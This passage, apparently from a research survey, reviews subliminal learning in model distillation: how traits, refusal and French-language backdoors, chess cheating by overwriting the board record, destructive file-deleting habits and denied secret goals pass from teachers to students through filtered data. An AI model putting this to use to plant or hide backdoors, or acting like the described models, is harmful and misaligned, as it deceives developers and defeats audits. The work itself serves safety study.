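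Another reason the theorem doesn't apply to the owl teacher is that its trait comes from a system prompt, which changes a model's activations but not its weights, so d is zero. The theorem fits a fine-tuned teacher, such as the misaligned one, but a full explanation must also cover how a prompt's effect ends up in the student's weights.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation that they called token entanglement. A language model computes the score of every possible next token from one internal vector. That vector has a few thousand entries, while the vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, so the model cannot set each score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". On this account, a teacher model that prefers owls writes "087" slightly too often,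 and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

Two later findings suggest that entanglement is not the full explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data and the preference still passed. Entanglement also fails to explain why a student with a preference for cats never gives "cat" as its least favourite animal. If "cat" had simply become more likely everywhere, it should appear as an answer to that question too.

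Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced the signal to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. At most positions in a list, an owl teacher and a cat teacher would choose the same number. At a few, one might choose 654 and the other 655, and only these few positions carry information about which teacher the student has. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) reports that leaving these positions out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

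How often each number appears, regardless of order, seems to carry much of the signal in some models and little in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger OLMo models. When earlier teams shuffled the teachers' numbers in experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, transfer dropped sharply.

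### Steering vector distillation

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how learning those numbers produces a taste for owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector (a direction in its activations). They define one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

v_teacher = average over x of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

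Here x is a request to continue a list of numbers, and h is the model's internal vector at the point where its reply begins. The teacher's vector is the average change in h from adding the trait prompt, and the student's vector is the average change in h from fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In students of an unprompted teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

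Two vectors can line up without one causing the other, so the team tested whether each vector was necessary for the effect and whether it was sufficient:

| Vector | Test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Necessary? | Removed it from the prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers | Almost no transfer |
| Teacher's | Sufficient? | Added it to the base model, without the trait prompt, to write the numbers | Students acquired the preference |
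| Student's | Necessary? | Reset the student's activations along it to the base model's values | More than half of the trait behaviour disappeared |
| Student's | Sufficient? | Added it to the base model without any fine-tuning | The model showed the trait much more often |

Under the proposed mechanism, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which number comes next, in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the other changes. The simplest way for the student to reproduce those changes is to shift its own activations along the same vector, which also makes it fond of cats.

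This account predicts which traits will pass. For 16 animals, the team added the teacher's vector directly to the base model and measured how strongly it changed the model's preferences. Students tended to pick up the animals whose vectors were effective. In Qwen, neither the vector nor the training had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Students also learned steering vectors that the team had chosen at random, but they acquired no recognisable trait from them.

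It would also explain why traits fail to pass between different models. A trait's slight effects on which numbers a model chooses depend on details of that model's weights, so another model's vector for the same trait should not help predict them. When the team steered OLMo with OLMo's own vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts.

Some evidence supports the idea that accidental features of the weights carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer rose by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. But the same paper reports that students imitate a steering vector only when their teacher was steered, not when it was prompted, which conflicts with Blank's main claim. In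 *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt recovered the teacher's vector from the data when they had steered the teacher, but not in preliminary tests with prompted teachers.

Tang and colleagues found that steerability also predicted transfer in their Pythia models, but they could not detect this link after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference. Blank and colleagues have better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the vector and saw the trait change. However, removing the student's vector left part of the preference in place, and they accept that the explanation is incomplete.

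### Low-rank training and the optimiser

In Blank's experiments, preferences passed only when training used both LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, while Adam scales each weight's step according to the usual size of its gradient. The training data push weakly but consistently along the teacher's vector. With plain gradient descent, a small share of the LoRA weights had gradients large enough to overwhelm this push. When the team froze those weights and gave all the others equal step sizes, the preference passed without Adam.

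Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect was a by-product of LoRA. Transfer was weak when the rank (the width of LoRA's narrow tables) was very low, strongest at middle ranks, weak again at high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned all the weights. But they did get transfer with plain gradient descent, a result Blank's team could not reproduce.

Feng and colleagues resolved much of this disagreement. Nief's team had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the best rate for each rank, the weak results at low ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named "cat" as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student.

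Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 500,000 different lists, it transferred the preference strongly, as did every rank the team tried. Plain gradient descent also worked with 100,000 different lists, but it failed with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, even though the number of training steps was the same. Tang and colleagues separately got transfer in a small Pythia model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together.

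Feng's explanation is that a student can fit its data in two ways. It can memorise the individual lists, which takes more capacity with every new list, or it can learn the one simple change that makes all of them more likely. A rank-1 update has little capacity for memorising, and a very large dataset makes memorising impractical. Consistent with this, penalties that kept a high-rank student close to its starting weights also strengthened transfer.

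This is a problem for a careful copier, because such penalties are a standard way to limit unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. LoRA also suits anyone without many chips, since it needs less computing power. A dataset that had no effect in one training run may pass on a strong trait in another, so a test of the data must use the same settings as the real run.

### How much the base model matters

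Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from many pairs of teacher and student. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and how much those students had gained over their own controls:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
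| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so a trait can transfer without a shared base model, but the typical gain is then tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed such long training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

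Using a different base model gave less protection in other tests. In all eight comparisons in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a separately trained Pythia model acquired the trait at least as well as a student that shared the teacher's base model. The paper attributes this to the final layer, where models trained on similar data arrange their tokens similarly.

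Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, using the teacher's probabilities for every token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. However, the student was trained on the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear" at every position, even in text that never mentioned bears. When the team removed animal names from the loss in a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from a visible signal.

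A similar caution applies to phantom transfer, in which a biased teacher answers everyday instructions and a filter removes every mention of the subject the teacher favours. Preferences have passed between model families this way. But Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often identify the preference from the filtered answers, so those answers still contain some related meaning.

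Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's reduces the risk of copying a hidden trait but doesn't eliminate it. DeepSeek trained its students of R1 from Qwen and Llama models, so a hidden trait of R1 would probably have passed only weakly through unrelated text. A company that trains a new model on text from an earlier model with the same base doesn't have this protection.

### Hidden effects without a biased writer

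A dataset can have a similar effect even if no biased model wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each entry has a request, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Their method, logit-linear selection, scores each entry by how much a system prompt would shift a model towards the preferred reply:

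w = [log p(preferred | request, prompt) − log p(rejected | request, prompt)] − [log p(preferred | request) − log p(rejected | request)]

Suppose a model assigns the preferred reply twice the probability of the rejected one, and three times the probability when its system prompt tells it to love owls. That entry's score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the entries with the highest scores, and a student then trains to favour their preferred replies. Each entry may be a sensible exchange about cooking or computers, but together they push the student the same way the owl prompt would.

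The effects are not limited to favourite animals. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, selected entries made models reply in a language that did not appear in the data or take on a different persona. The selection also worked on models with different designs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that these effects reach other student models, unlike those of the original number lists. Choosing a student with a different base model is therefore much less useful against this route. Instead, the copier would need to know who selected the data and how.

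### How brittle the effect is

A small change to the system prompt can make a transferred preference almost disappear. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they asked the student for its favourite animal under the same prompt, its answer contained "wolf" 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 1 per cent under Qwen's usual prompt and 13 per cent with no system prompt.

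In students trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, most of the effect came from LoRA's changes at a single word, the name "Qwen". The preference largely remained when those changes were active only at that word, and largely disappeared when they were active everywhere except there. Because the effect is this brittle, a tester who uses a different system prompt from the eventual users could miss it, much as a tester can miss a backdoor without its trigger.

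Results also vary by chance. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. *Subliminal Steering* describes topics that transfer strongly with one seed and weakly or not at all with another, even though its method strengthens the signal. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did.

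Some apparent failures come from the scoring, because a test for one exact answer can understate how much a student has changed. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday replies. Nief's students whose teacher's animal was the wolf often chose "wolverine", which a strict search for the word "wolf" would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

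Nobody can yet explain why errors in predicting digits change the particular weights that also affect a model's preferences. Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change how much transfers, even between models of the same size and design. They also found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one at different times during their initial training, which may partly explain the effect of swapping.

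It is also unclear how far findings about favourite animals apply to more complex traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can pass through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on numbers can shift how a model represents images. Feng and colleagues suspect that very low ranks work best for animal preferences because such preferences are simple changes to a model, and that complex traits may need higher ranks. Their evidence is only preliminary, so a copier cannot yet choose a rank that would keep complex traits out.

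## Which hidden behaviours students inherit

Researchers who study inherited faults nearly always plant them first. They give a teacher a backdoor, a bad habit or an unusual skill, distil a student from that teacher, and test whether the student has the same trait. Planting makes the result easier to interpret, because the base model lacked the trait or had much less of it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary teachers have such faults.

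Whether a student inherits a hidden behaviour depends on the behaviour, on whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its output probabilities, and on how closely the two models are related.

### Exam knowledge and a refusal backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues sent two planted properties through the same four channels. Some of their teachers had trained on exam questions, and others had learned to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Each teacher then either wrote number lists or answered everyday questions from Dolly, a public collection of requests. The students trained on 3,000 of these examples, using either the text or the teacher's probabilities for each token. The table gives averages over four students:

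| | Number lists, text | Number lists, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on GPQA (points) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Refusals when the trigger appears | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The gains on GPQA are very small. Even 4.8 points is only nine or ten questions, and the students started at 24 to 29 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25. In the clean-teacher control, which used the smaller Qwen student, the exam-trained teacher's student was ahead by two questions with the probabilities for number lists and by ten with Dolly text, and even ten could be chance on so short a test.

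ARC-Challenge gives better evidence. In the same control, the gap was at least 41 questions in every channel, and the teacher had trained on different questions from the test. But only the Qwen students improved clearly. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma had little room to improve. This is true of the larger Gemma student, which started at 89 per cent, but the smaller one started at 78 per cent and still changed by less than a percentage point in every channel.

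The refusal backdoor hardly passed through text. When the trigger appeared, students trained on text refused about as rarely as their base models. Students trained on the probabilities for Dolly answers refused between 19 and 85.5 per cent of the time, although they had seen no examples of the backdoor.

The choice of trigger probably helped the behaviour pass to the student. It combined the words "name", "difference" and "many", which are common in Dolly questions. If a question contains only one of them, the teacher answers normally but may give a refusal a slightly higher probability. A student that sees only the text can't learn from this change in probability. The made-up trigger "BadMagic" passed less well, producing refusals in 11 to 41.5 per cent of prompts. With number lists, the common words produced refusals in only 2 per cent of prompts in the larger Gemma student trained on probabilities,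 while the trigger 86465 produced them in 35 per cent.

### A backdoor that passed through numbers

*Beyond Owls* describes a teacher that answered in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Three students trained on its probabilities for about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names and no French. They then answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name, and to none with a man's name or no name. Individual students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent. For women's names that the teacher had not trained on, the rate was 20.2 per cent.

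Another student picked up a backdoor of this kind from text alone, but it needed 4.5 million lists. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples, and its rate of French answers reached 17 per cent before ending at 8.5 per cent.

Mansurov's students had only 3,000 lists, which is 30 times fewer than the French backdoor needed with probabilities and 1,500 times fewer than it needed with text. The amount of data could therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies. *Beyond Owls* also kept only the most characteristic half of the teacher's answers. Its main experiment limited LoRA to the attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text. When LoRA of the same rank was applied to the other layers as well, French answers never exceeded 1 per cent.

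The two backdoors also differ because a language model already distinguishes women's names from men's but has no prior association with 86465. Neither team varied these factors one at a time across both backdoors. A copier can reasonably expect to avoid copying most backdoors when using a few thousand text examples without the trigger, but not when using a few million.

### When the training prompts contain the trigger

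An attacker who can also add prompts to the training data has a much easier job. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse requests containing the string "tq". They then put "tq" into 150 of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation.

A small Qwen student refused 95 per cent of requests ending in "tq" after full distillation, and 62 per cent after training on the teacher's text alone. A third student, trained without a teacher on human-written answers with the refusal added to the 150 prompts, refused only about 10 per cent. But Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher refused 87 to 93 per cent, so the poisoned examples were enough to create the backdoor in those models. A developer who checked only the teacher would not have prevented it.

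A student's backdoor can also respond to different inputs from its teacher's. The Qwen teachers refused 99 per cent of requests ending in any of six other two-letter strings, while their students refused 44 per cent. Gemma teachers refused 44 to 89 per cent of requests with "tq" in the middle, while their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent. Those students still refused at least 85 per cent of requests ending in "tq", so someone who tested them only with the trigger in the middle would have greatly underestimated the backdoor.

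When no training prompt contained "tq", students in all three families showed no sign of the backdoor. However, Sumit and colleagues counted only replies that began with the teacher's exact refusal. That measure would also have missed the refusals of Mansurov's student models, which were worded differently from the teacher's.

On-policy distillation does not prevent this kind of attack. Song and Zheng describe an experiment with a backdoored teacher and prompts that contained the trigger. The student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger appeared. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

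### New skills and cheating at chess

*Beyond Owls* tested whether a student could acquire a skill it had never had, using an invented one: computing the outputs of a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher learned this skill from 50,000 examples. A student then learned from the teacher's probabilities for word lists and everyday answers, with all digits and related words removed.

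The teacher's predictions accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the student's for 38 per cent. A simple linear formula fitted to the examples accounted for 27 per cent. With two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than the formula, so the evidence that they learned the harder part of the skill is weak. The students did learn the answer format. All of the first student's replies were four whole numbers, compared with 0.1 per cent of the base model's. A student trained on text alone also learned this format, but its predictions were not useful.

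A skill passed more easily when the student already had part of it. After training on text from a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student counted correctly 44.1 per cent of the time, compared with 26.6 per cent for a control student with an ordinary teacher. The control's score was about the same as the base model's. The first student's score rose to 59.8 per cent when both it and its teacher used LoRA only in the attention layers. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, did no better than its own control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

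The same team also planted a tendency to cheat. In their chess task, a model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. A steering vector made the teacher cheat in almost every game. Three students were then trained on the teacher's probabilities for 100,000 number lists. They tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games on average, compared with 10.9 per cent for the base model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games. Each student played only 64 games, but the three students' rates of 62.5, 62.5 and 50.0 per cent were all far above those of the controls. The base model already cheated sometimes, so the training strengthened an existing tendency.

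### Attitudes to harm in correct science answers

Copiers tend to distil from correct answers to useful questions, rarely from number lists, and to want a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026) tested this case in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal, and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained three kinds of student on the answers.

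The researchers measured harm avoidance as the share of workplace scenarios in which a model gives up some of its goal to avoid harming people. The harm-accepting teacher scored 25 per cent and the harm-avoiding teacher 56. Their Qwen2.5-7B students scored 31 and 59 respectively, a gap of 28 points. Students based on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different company, scored 28 and 52, a gap of 23 points. The students also improved at the exam questions, as intended. Tests of whether they refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

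The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral-8B showed the same pattern with smaller differences, and the Granite students hardly differed. The results show that a disposition can pass between base models through useful text, but not that it usually does.

Tang and Yen then looked for the signal at divergence tokens, which made up about 2 per cent of positions. They left these positions out of training, and compared the result with leaving out as many random ones:

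| Gap in harm avoidance (points) | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

A few words had a disproportionate effect, but even without them the students differed clearly. When another model rewrote the answers, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still more careful in all nine combinations of rewriter and student.

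The model used to rewrite the teacher's answers also affected the student's behaviour. When Ministral-8B rewrote the unmodified teacher's answers, the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points from its level before distillation. When Granite rewrote them, it rose by 18.6 points. The choice of rewriter therefore made a difference of 33 points, more than the choice between the harmful and the careful teacher had made without rewriting.

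Later alignment training helped but did not remove the teacher's influence. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31 to 39 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 28 to 66 per cent for Granite. Students of the unmodified teacher reached 52 and 73 per cent after the same training. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples instead lowered harm avoidance to between 3 and 8 per cent.

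The disposition also passed to students through on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them, although the gaps shrank to about 7 and 9 points. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found the same for a broader form of misalignment. This method may weaken such a trait, but students can still acquire it.

### Filtered records from a destructive agent

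An agent's attitude to harm matters most when the agent can act on it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "purge", and trained students on the rest.

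The team then gave the students tasks that could be solved with or without deletion, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Llama students with the same base model as the teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the base model. Some of this increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit, because students of a control teacher did the same in 6.9 per cent of trials. The control teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletion. The students' plans were much shorter than the base model's, so students of either teacher learned to act at once instead of investigating first.

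In a second test, the agents could look things up before acting, and their commands took effect in a simulated system. The biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of runs, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control and 6.4 per cent for the base model.

These averages hide large differences between training runs. In the first test, three runs of the same experiment gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. Removing one overlooked plan that used a purge command, then training again, raised the 8.8 per cent figure to 27.8, the opposite of what one would expect if the student had learned the habit from that plan. The reported effects were larger in an earlier version based on only 20 tasks. A copier who trains one student and finds it harmless can't assume that another trained on the same data will be harmless too.

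Students based on Qwen2.5 chose a destructive action first in 25.5 per cent of trials, but their base model already did so in 16.2 per cent, and one of the three students did so in only 3.6 per cent. Transfer to a different base model is therefore much less certain here than transfer between identical base models. All the students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase appeared. Depending on the run, this teacher was destructive in 18 to 64 per cent of triggered trials. Its students did not inherit this response to the trigger, which changed their behaviour by at most one percentage point. The null result fits Mansurov's findings for text, but the weak teacher could also explain it. In the main experiment, the students trained on only 64 to 245 filtered plans, far too few to rule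 out an effect like the one *Beyond Owls* found with millions of examples.

### Secrets that students admit

A student model does not necessarily inherit a hidden habit and the ability to conceal it together. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers. Each had a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained to deny it. The researchers then trained ordinary copies of the same model on the probabilities the teachers assigned to answers to everyday requests.

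When asked directly about their hidden goals, the teachers confessed 22 per cent of the time and the students 65 per cent. The student figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the highest rate found at any point in training. Students of a teacher with no hidden behaviours, scored the same way, falsely confessed at most 1.5 per cent of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours, so most of the confessions reflect something learned from the teacher.

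One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single replies, which can't show such a change, yet the student described the habit in more than 80 per cent of its answers. For habits that can appear in a single reply, removing the examples that showed them made no significant difference.

Smaller Llama students with a different base model confessed only 18 per cent of the time. They may still have had the habits, because the test measured confessions rather than behaviour. Confessions also rose to only 7 per cent when the teachers had been trained by a different method to conceal their habits. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that those teachers knew less about their own habits, but stronger concealment could also explain the low rate.

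### How much of a fault passes

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how a student's fault grows with its teacher's. They used steering vectors to weaken the refusals of two teachers by different amounts, and had each answer 1,000 harmless requests. They then trained students of the same model on the answers. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests:

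| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's rate divided by the increase in the teacher's:

transfer ratio = (student of steered teacher − student of normal teacher) / (steered teacher − normal teacher)

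For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. The Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe along with their teachers, while the Llama-2 students stayed safe until the teacher answered nearly every harmful request. A safe student is therefore weak evidence of a safe teacher. The threshold is uncertain because each figure comes from one student. König and colleagues also did not test random steering directions, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher in any direction.

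A student can also end up with a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* compares how much training raised the probability of each of 30 related answers. In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite still came first in 24.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the 3.3 per cent expected by chance.

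When other answers overtook the teacher's favourite, they were often similar to it. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured vermilion, a student gave "red" a probability over 50,000 times higher than a control student did, but "vermilion" only 1.2 times higher. The experiments cover colours, animals and cities, but if faults behave in the same way, testers should look for similar faults as well as the one they know the teacher has.

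### Faults that nobody planted

Ordinary teacher models make mistakes that nobody planted, and a student can't distinguish them from the behaviour it is meant to learn. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates this with a teacher deliberately made to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students picked up the misspelling even though it never occurs in the training data. Unplanted faults are harder to identify as inherited, because a student could have acquired them in other ways.

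In a harmless example, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and the mentions increased over several generations of models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins.

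The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread such a habit, especially when it reuses a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the data. This is good evidence that an accidental habit can spread widely before its developer finds the cause. But the goblins were visible in the text, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of reused outputs from that of the reward.

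A more serious case is the censorship in DeepSeek's R1, which declines to discuss some politically sensitive subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1's six released students for the same censorship with 10,030 prompts. In one example, a student responded to a sensitive question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and pointing to the company's official documents. Its base model is very unlikely to have called itself that, so at least this form of refusal must have come from DeepSeek's training. R1's refusals may have been among the 800,000 training examples, in which case the students copied them along with everything else. Four of the six students also started from models made by Alibaba, another Chinese company, and those models may have had restrictions of their own.

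Some released models give another developer's name when asked who made them. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats these answers as a sign of distillation, and suggests that Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 had learned much of Claude's safety behaviour. But a model can also pick up these names from chatbot text on the public internet, or make them up. Microsoft's Phi-4, which did learn from GPT models, still mostly named Microsoft as its developer or co-developer.

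Distillation can make a student less safe even when its teacher is fairly safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), 3.1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, but its students became less safe than they had been before distillation. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses and that the new training made the students forget some of their earlier safety training. Only the first effect would be inheritance, and a control with neutral data could help separate the two.

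These cases make it likely that students inherit visible habits from ordinary teachers. None of them shows a naturally occurring fault passing through text that contains no trace of it. The evidence for that comes entirely from planted faults:

| Planted behaviour | Channel | Student's base model | Student | Comparison | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science skill | Text of number lists | Smaller Qwen3 | 56.3% | 47.4% (clean teacher) | Mansurov and colleagues |
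| Refusal backdoor | Text of everyday answers | Same | 1.5% | 1.5% (base model) | Mansurov and colleagues |
| Refusal backdoor | Probabilities for everyday answers | Same | 85.5% | 1.5% (base model) | Mansurov and colleagues |
| French backdoor | Probabilities for number lists | Same | 23.5% | 0% (no trigger) | *Beyond Owls* |
| French backdoor | Text of 4.5 million number lists | Same | 8.5% | 0% (no trigger) | *Beyond Owls* |
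| Letter counting | Text of everyday answers | Same | 44.1% | 26.6% (ordinary teacher) | *Beyond Owls* |
| Letter counting | Text of everyday answers | Different | 9.5% | 9.3% (ordinary teacher) | *Beyond Owls* |
| Cheating at chess | Probabilities for number lists | Same | 58.3% | 10.9% (base model) | *Beyond Owls* |
| Harm avoidance, lowered | Text of science answers | Different (Granite) | 28.1% | 51.5% (careful teacher) | Tang and Yen |
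| Harm avoidance, lowered | Teacher's scores only | Different (Granite) | 33.4% | 42.5% (careful teacher) | Tang and Yen |
| Destructive first action | Text of filtered plans | Same | 35.5% | 6.9% (reversible actions) | Dang and colleagues |
| Destructive first action | Text of filtered plans | Different | 25.5% | 16.2% (base model) | Dang and colleagues |
| Admitting a secret habit | Probabilities for everyday answers | Same | 65% | 22% (teacher) | Prasanna and colleagues |
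| Admitting a secret habit | Probabilities for everyday answers | Smaller Llama | 18% | 22% (teacher) | Prasanna and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests | Text of harmless answers | Same (Qwen2.5) | 60% | 6% (normal teacher) | König and colleagues |

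## Copying a model through its public interface

Someone who distils a competitor's model sees only what the competitor's service returns. This is usually just text, so they have to rely on sequence distillation. A developer who distils its own model, or a model whose licence allows distillation, can also use the model's probabilities and internal activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

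### The campaigns and their scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically sensitive subjects |
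| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The companies mostly wanted particular skills. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the total. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

In September a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, though they accept that the technique itself is legitimate.

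Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but we can't tell from the list as written which models DeepSeek distilled to train the original R1.

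Outsiders cannot verify much of the attribution because the account records belong to the American companies. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with supporting evidence from other firms. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) noted that the accusation appeared to rest on the American companies' suspicions. OpenAI later linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee that the number of exchanges is a count of what Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. It does not show how many replies ended up in anyone's training data.

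### A standard technique and its disputed contribution

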